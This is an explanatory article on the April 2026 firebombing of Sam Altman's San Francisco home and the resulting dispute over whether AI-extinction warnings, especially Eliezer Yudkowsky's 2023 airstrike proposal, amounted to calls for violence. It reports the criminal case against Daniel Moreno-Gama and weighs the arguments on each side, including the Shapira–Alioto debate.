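# The Debate over Whether AI Doom Rhetoric Incited the April 2026 Attacks on Sam Altman

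## The attacks and the accusation that followed

In April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, later the same morning. Federal investigators said he was carrying a document about AI's risk to humanity. Two days later, a gunshot was reported near the house. People then disputed whether those who warn that AI could cause human extinction had helped bring about the violence. Critics pointed to these warnings, especially a 2023 essay in which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called for the destruction of rogue data centers. AI safety advocates rejected the accusation, and some replied that AI companies had issued grave warnings of their own.

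### April 10 and April 12

The most detailed official account of the firebombing comes from FBI special agent Alexis Villalobos, whose sworn affidavit accompanies the federal charges. In the *Criminal Complaint* (2026), which refers to Altman only as "Victim-1", Villalobos alleges that Moreno-Gama walked up to two neighboring houses, both of them Altman's, at about 3:37 a.m. on Friday, April 10. He allegedly threw a lit Molotov cocktail, which set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and then fled. According to Metro Weekly's *Sam Altman's Home Firebombed, Then Shot At Days Later* (2026), security guards put out the flames before they did much damage, and nobody was hurt.

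At about 5:00 a.m., according to Villalobos, Moreno-Gama arrived at OpenAI's headquarters and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff told investigators that he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. San Francisco police arrested him there and seized incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a blue lighter and the document. The Associated Press, in *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), put the firebomb at about 4 a.m. and the scene at the headquarters, about three miles away, less than an hour later, while the affidavit's times are nearly an hour and a half apart.

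The circumstances of the gunfire are much less clear. Officers went to Russian Hill, Altman's neighborhood, at 2:56 a.m. on Sunday, April 12, after a report of "possible shots fired", according to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026). Investigators traced a car that had driven past a residence at around that time, searched a home elsewhere in the city, seized three firearms and arrested a 25-year-old woman and a 23-year-old man. The police statement does not mention Altman. Officers booked the pair for negligent discharge of a firearm, an offense that involves no intent to hit anyone.

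News reports made stronger claims than the police had made in writing. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire*, Shapiro (2026) cited police as saying that shots had hit the residence. Metro Weekly, citing a police report, described a Honda that pulled up at the property's entrance and a passenger who appeared to fire one round from the window. However, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News (2026) that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated anyone was targeting his home. OpenAI had little reason to play down a second attack on its chief executive, so the denial deserves some weight.

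The two people arrested over the gunfire were later released. As of Metro Weekly's report in April, prosecutors had not formally charged them, though the district attorney's office said it was still investigating. Nobody has shown that they had a motive related to AI. People who speak of "the attacks" on Altman in the plural are therefore counting an event that may have had nothing to do with him, and the debate over doom rhetoric depends on the firebombing alone.

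A shooting in Indianapolis days before the firebombing also affected the reaction. Somebody fired at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councilman, and left a note opposing data centers, which house the computers that AI systems run on. Because the two attacks came so close together, some people saw them as the start of a pattern. But people oppose data centers for many reasons, including electricity bills, water, noise and land use, so the note is not evidence that its writer feared human extinction.

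### The charges and the case so far

Both the federal government and the state of California are prosecuting Moreno-Gama. He has pleaded not guilty to the state charges, and no court has convicted him.

The federal complaint, filed on April 13, charges him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. The firearm count does not depend on a gun, because the federal definition Villalobos cites covers any "destructive device", including incendiary bombs. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced the case in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), which gives the penalties as five to 20 years in prison for the explosives count and up to ten years for the firearm count.

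The claim that the government regards the attack as terrorism comes from the same announcement. In it, U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that Moreno-Gama acted to change public policy or to coerce officials. The Associated Press quoted the part about domestic terrorism without the condition. Neither count in the complaint is a terrorism charge.

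State prosecutors went for more serious crimes. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists eight counts for the house:

- two of attempted murder;
- attempted arson, and arson of a gate;
- possession of an incendiary device;
- possession of a destructive device in a public place, and possession of one with intent to injure;
- igniting a destructive device with intent to murder.

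Three more counts concern the headquarters: attempted criminal threats, possession of a flammable substance, and attempted arson of an occupied building. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins alleged that the defendant had tried to kill both Altman and a security guard at the residence. She estimated a possible sentence of 19 years to life, according to the Associated Press.

Attempted murder requires an intent to kill, and the two sides disagree about whether Moreno-Gama had one. The San Francisco District Attorney alleges that he traveled from Texas with a knife, a gun, ammunition and a list of targets, and chose an hour when Altman would be asleep. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" after his first court appearance on April 14 and said that he had been going through an acute mental health crisis, Bloomberg Government reported in *Sam Altman Attacker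 Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

He entered his plea on May 5. At a bail hearing soon afterward, state court Judge Kenneth Wine refused to release him. According to the Courthouse News article *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, the lawyers argued over how he could be both mentally ill and a careful planner. Ward told the judge that her client had no criminal history, had sought treatment for psychosis and had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February. The prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, said he had spent weeks arranging a car, a gun, ammunition and kerosene, and complained that the defense had blacked out most of the doctor's report it provided. Wine acknowledged that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill, but found clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public.

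In June the question arose of whether he had acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026), citing records obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his San Francisco hotel on April 8 to request a late checkout for him. The records reportedly also show that he spent that night in Redding, in far northern California; the authorities have not said why. On April 12 a housekeeper reportedly found a firearm in a room registered to him at the San Francisco hotel. The phone call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but if police establish that someone helped him, the search for what influenced him would have to include that person.

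The latest hearing with a published account took place on July 8. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that qualifies him for mental health diversion, a California procedure in which a judge can suspend the prosecution and send a defendant to treatment. His lawyers were seeking diversion in June, but Ward told reporters in July that they were not pursuing it for the time being. She said he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment. The court set a preliminary hearing for August 19 to decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial.

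A trial may do little to settle whether AI doom rhetoric incited the attacks. Prosecutors have to prove what Moreno-Gama did and what he intended, but none of the charges requires them to show whose books he had read or whose warnings he believed.

### The people and the vocabulary

By April 13, Fortune (2026) had called the suspect a 20-year-old "AI doomer" in a headline. The term is a common and often hostile label for someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause human extinction. People given the label range from researchers who consider the danger serious but unlikely, to writers who expect the worst unless governments step in. They often state their view as a p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory, but the figure is a personal judgment. Two people with the same p(doom) may have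 different catastrophes and time spans in mind, and may favor quite different responses.

Yudkowsky is the best-known person to whom both supporters and critics apply the label. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and has argued since the 2000s that a machine much more intelligent than people would probably kill them, without malice, while pursuing goals that its makers had failed to control. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, argue that if any company or country builds superhuman AI with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. They propose an international ban.

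Liron Shapira hosts Doom Debates, an online show on which he argues with guests about whether AI will end humanity and asks them for their p(doom). John Alioto and Steven Balik also take part in the dispute over rhetoric. Alioto uses "violent rhetoric" to mean language that names or depicts violence, whether or not it asks anyone to commit it. A call for violence is narrower, a statement that asks for violence to be used. The parties disagree over whether a proposal for a law that states would enforce by force counts as a call for violence. Much of the argument consists of one side showing that a passage is violent rhetoric and the other replying that it is not a call for violence, and both can be right about the same passage.

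Several protest groups came under suspicion as well. PauseAI campaigns by legal means to halt the development of the most capable AI systems. PauseAI US is a separate organization. Stop AI is known for civil disobedience, such as blocking the entrances to AI companies' offices. PauseAI had the most to explain because Moreno-Gama had joined its online forum about two years earlier, though the group told the Associated Press that he had never had a role in it.

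### What the accusation has to show

Jenkins, the prosecutor, made an early version of the accusation at her news conference on April 13, when she said that the nation should reflect on "the often incendiary rhetoric" in discussions of AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Altman had asked for calmer language in a blog post hours after the attack. Jenkins's phrase could cover many people, including those who are angry about lost jobs and have never thought about extinction. The critics who blamed AI doomers made a more specific accusation, which requires more evidence.

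The accusation is usually one of incitement, a word with two meanings that the debate tends to confuse. In US law, it means speech that is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action, but in ordinary use it can mean any words that stir people to violence. Under either meaning, a critic who blames particular speakers for the firebombing has to support several claims, each with a different kind of evidence.

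One version of the accusation is that the speakers called for violence. Readers can check this against what the speakers wrote, chiefly Yudkowsky's 2023 essay.

A critic who finds no such call for violence can still argue that the belief itself implies it. On this argument, someone convinced that a few companies are about to kill every human being would conclude that those companies should be attacked, however often the speakers recommend treaties and peaceful protest. Quotations cannot settle whether that conclusion follows, because it depends on ethics and on whether violence would serve the believer's aim.

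The critic must also show that the words led Moreno-Gama to act. His writings, messages and medical history are relevant evidence. Showing that he feared extinction and that Yudkowsky had written about it isn't enough, because he could have got that fear from many other sources, and because a man in psychosis may seize on ideas that have no effect on millions of other readers.

Proof that the rhetoric influenced the attacker would not settle whether the speakers are responsible for what he did. John Hinckley was obsessed with the film *Taxi Driver* before he shot President Reagan in 1981, and hardly anyone holds its director responsible. A critic who blames the people who warn about AI has to argue that, unlike the director, they either meant to provoke an attack or should have foreseen one and could have spoken differently without giving up anything true.

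## Whether the call to destroy rogue data centers was a call for violence

Critics who say that AI doomers called for violence usually rely on one sentence, which Yudkowsky published in TIME magazine on March 29, 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier, and an open letter had just asked all AI companies to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. Yudkowsky respected the people who signed the letter but did not join them, because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay he published after the attack on Altman's house, he recalled that TIME had given him only one day to write his article.

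### What the article proposed

Because Yudkowsky expected superhuman AI to kill everyone no matter who built it, he asked for a worldwide, indefinite moratorium on new large training runs, the long and expensive computations that produce the most powerful AI systems. The moratorium would bind governments and armed forces as well as companies. He considered one exception, for systems trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, but said he would drop it if it complicated matters.

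Governments would also shut down the existing large clusters of GPUs, the specialized chips that companies use to train their models. They would limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, and lower the limit as engineers found ways to get the same result with less computing. Countries would immediately make agreements to stop the forbidden work from moving abroad, and would track every GPU sold.

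Yudkowsky proposed force only after these measures. He wrote that if intelligence showed "a country outside the agreement" was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

In his next paragraph, Yudkowsky wanted governments to announce that they ranked preventing extinction by AI above "preventing a full nuclear exchange". Allied nuclear powers would say they accepted some risk of such an exchange if that was necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs. This proposal gets less attention than the one about airstrikes, although a nuclear exchange could kill hundreds of millions of people and an airstrike might kill only the staff of one building.

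Only governments could carry out this program. Yudkowsky described what policymakers would have to do, and he did not ask readers of the article to act against a company, a building or a person.

### The reaction in 2023

The article prompted a question at a White House press briefing, and hostile readings appeared within days. According to Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, Yudkowsky's plan would "inevitably cause a wider war" and leave millions or even billions dead. That overstated his position, since he had written of some risk of nuclear war, not a certainty. The headline was fairer, because he had ranked extinction by AI as worse than nuclear war.

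In Twitter notes that now accompany the TIME text, Yudkowsky denied on March 31 that he had suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to join. He said he had meant that the allies should destroy a dangerous data center with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. The article's wording fits this explanation, because it named an airstrike and spoke of running a risk. The clarification corrects a misquotation but doesn't make the policy much safer, because a government that bombs a nuclear power after a threat of retaliation shares responsibility for the consequences.

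The idea that Yudkowsky wanted to "nuke" data centers had some basis in a looser, spoken remark. In the comments under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a reader recalled him once imagining a treaty that provided for the United States and China to use nuclear weapons. A reply, evidently by Yudkowsky, explains that he had been improvising a picture of a world that had survived, not proposing a policy. He withdrew the example and apologized for it.

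Other critics worried less about nuclear weapons than about what the article might provoke at home. Mike Solana, who runs the technology publication Pirate Wires, complained in *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* that Yudkowsky had moved the argument "in the direction of violence". He ended by warning, "You're going to get someone killed." Solana quoted the words about the airstrike accurately, but in summarizing the plan he turned a willingness to destroy one data center as a last resort into a rule to "airstrike any country that attempts to build new GPU clusters".

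The most prominent accuser was Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies. His manifesto of June 6, 2023, *Why AI Will Save the World*, told people to stop "freaking out" about AI (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*). Andreessen (2023) wrote that believers in killer AI wanted restrictions that went as far as "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war", and linked to Yudkowsky's article. A few lines later he wrote that their position "is already calling for physical violence".

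By then the accusation had lost most of its detail. Andreessen mentioned neither a treaty nor that states would be the ones using force, and he attributed one man's proposal to a whole camp. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the manifesto, objected that Yudkowsky was hardly a typical critic of AI. Many people who feared extinction also disliked the airstrike proposal. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, one reader who was "genuinely frightened" of advanced AI called bombing Chinese data centers suicidal and thought the plan made sense only for someone with a p(doom) above 99%.

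### Whether enforcing a law is violence

Yudkowsky made his main defense on March 30, the day after publication. He argued that all law rests on force, since people who defy a law go to jail and guards may shoot those who try to escape. He said an effective treaty may require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He had learned from George Orwell and the novelist Robert Heinlein to admit such consequences openly, and he thought critics were punishing him for doing so. He added that "violence" in ordinary speech tends to mean unlawful force, so a person who says "I do not endorse the use of violence" does not mean that nobody may fight off a mugger or that governments must abolish taxes.

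He argued that the distinction between lawful and unlawful force matters even where the law is bad. He did not claim that lawful force is always right, and he allowed that one can make a case for John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that people can predict the force of a well-run state and avoid it. They know that nobody will shoot them if they pay their taxes, but they have no such rule to follow to avoid being attacked by a man with a firebomb.

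Others in AI safety make the same distinction. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the leading voices on extinction risk have condemned all violence except what a state needs to enforce its laws. On April 18, 2026, eight days after the firebombing, Shapira and Alioto debated whether that exception amounts to a call for violence. Shapira had challenged anyone who thought that people like him had called for violence to defend the claim on his show, and Alioto, an AI engineer who has worked with Microsoft and Google, accepted. Shapira published the debate as *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* Both men began by agreeing that lawless violence is always wrong.

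Alioto argued that a sentence that names an airstrike contains violence and is therefore violent rhetoric. He treated the airstrike's legality, its justification, and the author's intent as separate questions. He kept asking Shapira to explain, without analogies, how "airstrike" could be anything other than violent.

Shapira answered by describing a policy as a tree of possibilities. On most branches, the major AI powers sign the treaty, nobody dares to build a forbidden data center, and no one gets hurt. An airstrike follows only on the branch where somebody ignores every warning. He thought it misleading to describe the whole policy by that branch. He saw the treaty as the main proposal and the airstrike as a qualification, and thought critics had reversed the two.

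The picture of the tree explains why nobody accuses a supporter of income tax of calling for violence, but it doesn't by itself distinguish a treaty from a robbery. A robber who promises that nobody will get hurt if the cashier opens the till is also describing a tree with mostly peaceful branches. The difference is the authority behind the threat, so Shapira's argument depends on the force being lawful. Yudkowsky himself gave the peaceful branches little weight, writing in his March 30 note that threatening force and not having to use it is "not very morally distinct" from using it.

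To show how broad Alioto's definition is, Shapira imagined a guard shooting a man who is about to plant a bomb in the Hoover Dam, and asked whether someone who supports a policy of shooting such intruders is using violent rhetoric. Alioto said yes, but added that the policy was justified. He excluded laws that end in a parking ticket and accepted that a law enforced by the death penalty "includes violence". His definition is consistent, but it covers anyone who argues for armed guards at a power station. It is also hard to reconcile with his claim that violent rhetoric "has zero value", because if a policy of shooting saboteurs is justified, somebody has to be able to propose it.

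Shapira used a hypothetical about the United Nations to ask Alioto whether democratic approval would keep Yudkowsky's article from counting as violent rhetoric. In it, world leaders find the article convincing and, with the support of 60 percent of the people in every country, vote unanimously for a treaty that allows airstrikes, in the worst case, on those who refuse to stop. Alioto said the article would still count as violent rhetoric because Yudkowsky wrote it before any treaty existed. He said Yudkowsky should have taken his violent language to the president and allied leaders in private instead of publishing it in a magazine. Alioto declined to say whether he would support the treaty itself.

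This was one of his weaker answers, because people have to propose a law before it exists. If it were improper to discuss enforcing a treaty that doesn't exist yet, nobody could argue in public for a new treaty backed by force, and voters would hear about the force only after their leaders had agreed to it. Making a magazine article calmer is a poor reason to keep voters uninformed about a policy that might start a war.

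### Countries that never signed

Alioto had a much better argument about who would be bombed. Shapira described the target as a country that breaks a treaty. Alioto replied that Yudkowsky had made no exception for countries that had never joined the treaty, and that those countries might be allies. He gave the example of the United States bombing a data center in Paris, even though France has not signed the treaty and the chips might only be streaming video games.

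Shapira conceded part of Alioto's point. He agreed that if only the United States and China signed, and they then bombed data centers in France or Russia, the agreement would not be much of an international treaty. The bombing could be called "internationally lawless", he said, and might be excessively violent. He found Alioto's complaint "totally valid" if it was that Yudkowsky should have insisted on many signatures.

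The text supports Alioto on this point. Yudkowsky wrote of "a country outside the agreement", so "rogue" covers governments that had never accepted the rule as well as those that broke it. People on both sides tend to quote only the words about the airstrike, which hides this. Yudkowsky did so himself in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, where he maintained that even out of context those words obviously referred to states protecting a ban that was already working. They do refer to states, but a reader who sees only those words would not guess that the target might have refused to join the agreement.

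Yudkowsky had conceded the substance of the objection by March 31, 2023. He acknowledged that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that an alliance that declared its intention to strike a non-signatory would be doing something "extraordinary". He defended this as necessary because the plan would be impossible if every country had to join voluntarily. His example was Britain, the United States and China preventing Russia from building a large GPU cluster. Yudkowsky's own notes contradict Shapira's defense that the article had the same structure as any proposal for an enforced international law.

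Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected nuclear site in Syria and noted that neither attack had led to a war. One reader replied that in both cases a nuclear power had hit a country without nuclear weapons, so neither was good evidence about bombing Russia. The Osirak case shows that a state can carry out such a strike and escape serious punishment, but its value as a legal precedent is doubtful because the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter.

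Another reader compared the plan to the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans germ weapons, and suggested that its members would act, perhaps with military force, against a country that stayed out and openly built such weapons. This guess about how governments would behave may be right, but the treaty still would not bind countries that hadn't joined it.

The argument from law enforcement is therefore weakest for the most unusual part of Yudkowsky's plan, airstrikes on countries outside the agreement. A tax evader lives under the tax law and may have had a vote on it, but a country outside the agreement has neither accepted the ban nor had a say in it. Yudkowsky's later test, whether people can predict and avoid the force, fits this case better than the word "lawful" does, because a clearly warned country could avoid an airstrike by not building the data center. The warning would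 not make the threat legal. Air forces would act on government orders, so the strikes would not be lawless violence like the firebombing, but many international lawyers would still call them illegal.

Alioto read more into Yudkowsky's words than they support. He said that the United States or another signatory would decide "unilaterally", a word Yudkowsky did not use. Yudkowsky wrote of multinational agreements and "allied nuclear countries", though he did not say how the allies would decide. Alioto's point about video games is harder to judge. Yudkowsky described the large clusters as the places "where the most powerful AIs are refined", which suggests that he had only those in mind. But his sentence about the airstrike mentions only "a GPU cluster", and he did not say how to determine what a cluster was being used for.

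Alioto also complained, correctly, that Yudkowsky made no exception for civilians. People work in data centers, and one could be located under a capital city. The article lists no steps between discovering a cluster and bombing it, apart from a general demand that governments announce their priorities in advance. Some forum readers assumed that diplomacy and economic sanctions would come first. Yudkowsky added the diplomacy in 2026 but still said nothing about the people inside the data center. Using North Korea as his example, he said the great powers would tell its government that they were terrified, ask it to shut the data center down, and use conventional weapons only if diplomacy failed.

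### Whether milder words would have served

Alioto wanted Yudkowsky to use less vivid language, such as "a strong deterrent" or "sufficient deterrent", though he did not object to deterrence or even to military force. He said that specific calls for violence alarm people and invite misreading, and that intelligent readers would have understood the milder wording.

Shapira thought lawmakers might applaud a call for strong deterrence and then settle on sanctions that cost an offending country a billion dollars a year, and that anyone who expected to get rich from superhuman AI would let the country pay them. On this account, Yudkowsky mentioned an airstrike to rule out token penalties. Alioto called the worry "absolutely reasonable" but still saw no need to mention an airstrike.

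Yudkowsky's further reason is that a threat can prevent a war only if the countries that might defy the ban understand it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he suggested that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook Britain's polite diplomatic language for weakness, and that Saddam Hussein similarly misread American signals before he invaded Kuwait in 1990. A commenter disputed the first example, saying that Hitler's foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, had assured him that the British were bluffing. If so, Hitler's mistake was to doubt that Britain meant its threat, and blunter wording might not have helped.

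Shapira then asked what Alioto would have thought if Yudkowsky had replaced the words about the airstrike with "Be willing to exercise sufficient enforcement". Alioto said he would have agreed with that sentence and would not have called it a call for violence, though he would have understood it to include possible military intervention. By his account, only the original wording was a call for violence, even though both versions could lead to the same airstrike.

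Alioto was even willing to let Yudkowsky write "up to and including military intervention". That would have addressed Shapira's worry about token fines better than "sufficient deterrent", but neither man pursued it. The phrase also breaks Alioto's own rule that a sentence is violent whenever it contains violence, because military intervention is violence too. When Shapira asked whether he really drew the line between that phrase and "airstrike", Alioto said no, he drew it at unilateral action, and returned to the missing exceptions for allies and civilians.

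Those are objections to the policy, and changing the words would not meet them. The phrase "sufficient enforcement" does not rule out attacking France or killing the night shift at a data center. As Shapira noticed during the debate, Alioto assumed those exceptions because the phrase made him imagine a broad coalition choosing among a phone call, sanctions and military action. In 2023, Yudkowsky had brought up Orwell's similar objection to euphemism, that soft words let readers support a brutal measure without thinking about the harm it does.

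Alioto's practical advice is still sound despite these problems. Two sentences that propose the same policy can affect readers differently, and the word "airstrike" has clearly harmed Yudkowsky's cause by letting his opponents discuss the bombing and ignore the treaty for three years. Alioto also accused him of appealing to emotion, which Shapira denied. The article as a whole certainly does, though the sentence about the airstrike is dry by comparison. Yudkowsky quoted an email from his partner about a little girl's first lost tooth and wrote of the fear that she would not get the chance to grow up.

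### Where Alioto and Shapira ended

Alioto changed his claim during the debate. Midway through, he insisted he was asking only about violent rhetoric and complained that Shapira kept jumping to "call for violence". Later he defined a call for violence as "an appeal for violent actions" and said the article was one. By the end he equated the two terms, saying "violent rhetoric is a call for violence".

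Describing violence is different from calling for it, since a novelist who describes a murder is not asking anyone to commit one. Yudkowsky, however, did ask governments to be ready to bomb a data center under certain conditions. Anyone who counts a conditional request for state force as a call for violence can fairly apply the term to his article, without having to claim that violent language is always a call for violence.

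Alioto said that the call to destroy rogue data centers was a call for violence, but that such an airstrike might be entirely lawful and morally justified. He said Yudkowsky had not called for lawless violence or vigilante justice, or for anyone to attack or firebomb a home, and he did not hold Yudkowsky responsible for people who did.

Shapira accepted that Alioto's definition was logically coherent. He would "happily agree" that the article was violent if every call for an enforced law counted as violence, but he thought this was a "pathological" way to use the word. He had once believed that people who made the airstrike the headline were being malicious, but he now thought many of them sincerely saw an enormous difference between "airstrike" and "sufficient enforcement".

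Shapira concedes more in his written introduction to the recording than he did on air. He agrees there that doomers are calling for violence as a last resort, after someone has egregiously violated an established policy, but argues that any governance proposal does the same. Alioto could have agreed with most of this. Their main remaining disagreement was about what the phrase "call for violence" suggests to someone who hears it, though they also argued briefly at the end about the separate question of whether a high p(doom) implies support for violence.

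In April 2026, the claim that Yudkowsky, a leading doomer, had called for violence was misleading. Someone who heard it days after the firebombing would naturally imagine an appeal to people like the man at Altman's gate. Yudkowsky had made no such appeal, and even his critic in the debate said so. It would be more accurate to say that he called on states to bomb data centers, if necessary, in countries that defy a ban on advanced AI, including countries that never agreed to it.

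## Whether believing in extinction commits a person to violence

A critic can accept that no AI doomer asked anyone to attack Sam Altman and still blame the belief that AI will cause human extinction. The argument from that belief to violence has three premises:

- If AI companies continue, their work will probably kill everyone.
- Killing the people who lead that work, or sabotaging it, would prevent this.
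- Violence that prevents everyone's death is justified.

Some critics argue that anyone who believes AI will cause human extinction has to endorse violence against AI companies. These critics rarely expect AI to kill anyone, so they don't accept the conclusion themselves. They want to show what doomers are committed to. When doomers condemn violence anyway, the critics infer that doomers either don't believe their own predictions or are holding back for tactical reasons and would change their minds if an attack looked likely to work.

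### Versions of the argument

The mildest version comes from the writer Sarah Haider. According to Shapira, who described her view at the end of his debate with Alioto, she said that if she had a high p(doom) she would call for violence or at least condone it, and that doomers ought to admit this. Shapira disagreed but thought she was arguing in good faith.

Jordan Schachtel made a harsher case in Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, published within days of the firebombing. He wrote that most AI safety advocates embrace utilitarian ethics, which judges actions by their consequences, and that under this view a larger harm justifies a more extreme response. Extinction is the largest harm, so he concluded that doomers had built an ideology "with no logical ceiling on justified action". He thought their condemnations of the attack seemed sincere, but said none of the prominent figures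 had explained what believers should do if persuasion failed, democracy proved too slow and the companies kept going.

According to NonZero Newsletter, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, tweeted that the attack was "the logical outcome" of the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which he gave as "If we build it everyone dies".

Many people on social media used this argument to challenge doomers. In posts collected by Zvi Mowshowitz, one user demanded that doomers decide whether trying to hurt Altman was "completely insane" or "totally sensible". Another, João Camargo, said that assassinations are "clearly justified" if AI leaders will probably cause extinction, and that it is incoherent to believe this and rule out force. A user called bone wrote that doomers who refuse to be violent are cowards and "believe in nothing". Mowshowitz considered the challenge a trap, since doomers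 would be treated as a menace if they supported violence and dismissed as frauds if they opposed it.

If believing in extinction did commit a person to violence, that might be a reason to speak carefully about extinction, but it would not show that AI is safe. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky mocks people who seem to think otherwise by imagining laws of physics that check whether a fact could help somebody argue for violence and, if it could, make sure it never comes true.

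### How Alioto changed his answer

The argument sounds more plausible when nobody specifies the violence. After their closing statements, Shapira put Haider's view to Alioto and asked whether a high p(doom) implies calling for violence or condoning it. Alioto said "Of course" and described the argument as "absolutely valid". Shapira then realized that they might have different things in mind, because they had just spent nearly an hour on military enforcement. He explained that the people he was answering thought doomers should condone attacks like the one on Altman's house. Alioto said "Absolutely not," and then, "I categorically reject it."

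His first answer makes sense given what he had said earlier. He thought a high p(doom) was false, and he kept repeating that anything follows from a false assumption. He had already told Shapira that the airstrike policy was logical given the belief, but that the reasoning was unsound because the belief was wrong. Someone who thinks this way can agree that doom implies violence without conceding anything. But if anything follows from a false belief, pacifism does too, so the principle can't show that this belief leads to violence in particular.

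Alioto defended his second answer by saying that people are not responsible for what others with the same beliefs do. Shapira noticed the change of subject and asked again whether, leaving responsibility aside, it would be rational for him to condone the attack. Alioto said no and pointed out that Shapira clearly didn't condone it, which was true but didn't explain why the belief doesn't commit him to condoning it. Alioto, a critic of doom rhetoric, found the conclusion plainly wrong when it was applied to an actual fire at a house, but he never said which premise he would reject.

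### Whether an attack could stop AI

Yudkowsky rejects the premise that violence would prevent extinction. He argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that a ban on superhuman AI is useless unless it applies everywhere, because a machine built in Iceland could kill people in California as easily as one built next door. Driving an AI company out of a city would therefore not protect its residents.

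Yudkowsky then argues that removing any one person or company would not stop AI development. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, decided the work was too dangerous and tried to close his laboratory, Yudkowsky expects that Google would fire and replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would move to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, competitors would buy that company's chips, since Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, cannot meet demand. No single researcher has the crucial secret either. If the person about to make the next discovery died, somebody else would make a different one a few months later.

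On this account, even if a leading AI executive sincerely changed their mind, it would not save anyone, and attacking that executive could hardly achieve more.

Yudkowsky contrasts stopping AI research with causes in which partial success does some good. Activists who stop one coal-fired power plant keep some carbon dioxide out of the air, even if every other plant stays open. But he thinks shutting down 5 percent of AI research would only slightly delay everyone's death, rather than save 5 percent of humanity.

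Krishnan's tweet left out this part of the thesis when it misquoted the book. The "anyone" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers every builder, so an attack on one achieves nothing because others could still build it. A reader who accepts the whole title has less reason to throw a firebomb at Altman than one who thinks OpenAI is uniquely dangerous.

People sometimes ask Yudkowsky why he doesn't attack the companies himself. He answers by asking whether they would conclude that superhuman AI was never going to happen if they read that police had arrested him for attacking an AI company's headquarters. He says he gets blank stares. He also compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which does not work however desperate the parent is. One reader objected that puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas Altman has a lot to do with AI, so the comparison would not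 persuade anyone tempted to attack him. The reader suggested a parent who kills cigarette smokers to stop a daughter's tumor from coming back. This is a better example because smokers seem connected to the disease, but killing them still does nothing for the child.

Yudkowsky takes the response to nuclear weapons after 1945 as his model. Many people then expected that every country would eventually get the bomb and use it. They built a system of international controls rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove that they believed this. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the controls, although they hated each other. A reader replied that this took two frightening events, Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis. That is a good reason to doubt that governments will agree on an AI treaty in time, but it does not make an attack more likely to succeed.

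Yudkowsky has a harder time answering the argument that a delay might be worth having. Another reader thought he was too dismissive of local efforts, since closing Google's AI laboratory might gain months in which to pass laws or learn how to control the technology. The reader meant lawful efforts, but someone could make the same argument for sabotage. A further comment distinguished the claim that individual violence does not help at all from the claim that it helps less than peaceful action. Yudkowsky often writes as if he had established the first claim, though he concedes that less research would mean "slightly more time".

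He doesn't need so strong a claim. He thinks that only an international ban can save anyone, so he has to weigh any months gained by an attack against the damage it does to the chances of a ban. A movement that needs the American and Chinese governments to cooperate could lose far more from being associated with arson than it would gain from briefly disrupting one company.

### What violence does to the cause

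*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong before the firebombing, gives the fullest list of ways violence could set back AI safety efforts. According to the essay, China's government would immediately stop dealing with any movement linked to violence by private groups, and politicians elsewhere would cancel their meetings with it. AI companies would cite security as a reason to classify their research and end outside audits. Executives who feared for their lives might speed up their work, hoping to be safer once they had the most powerful technology.

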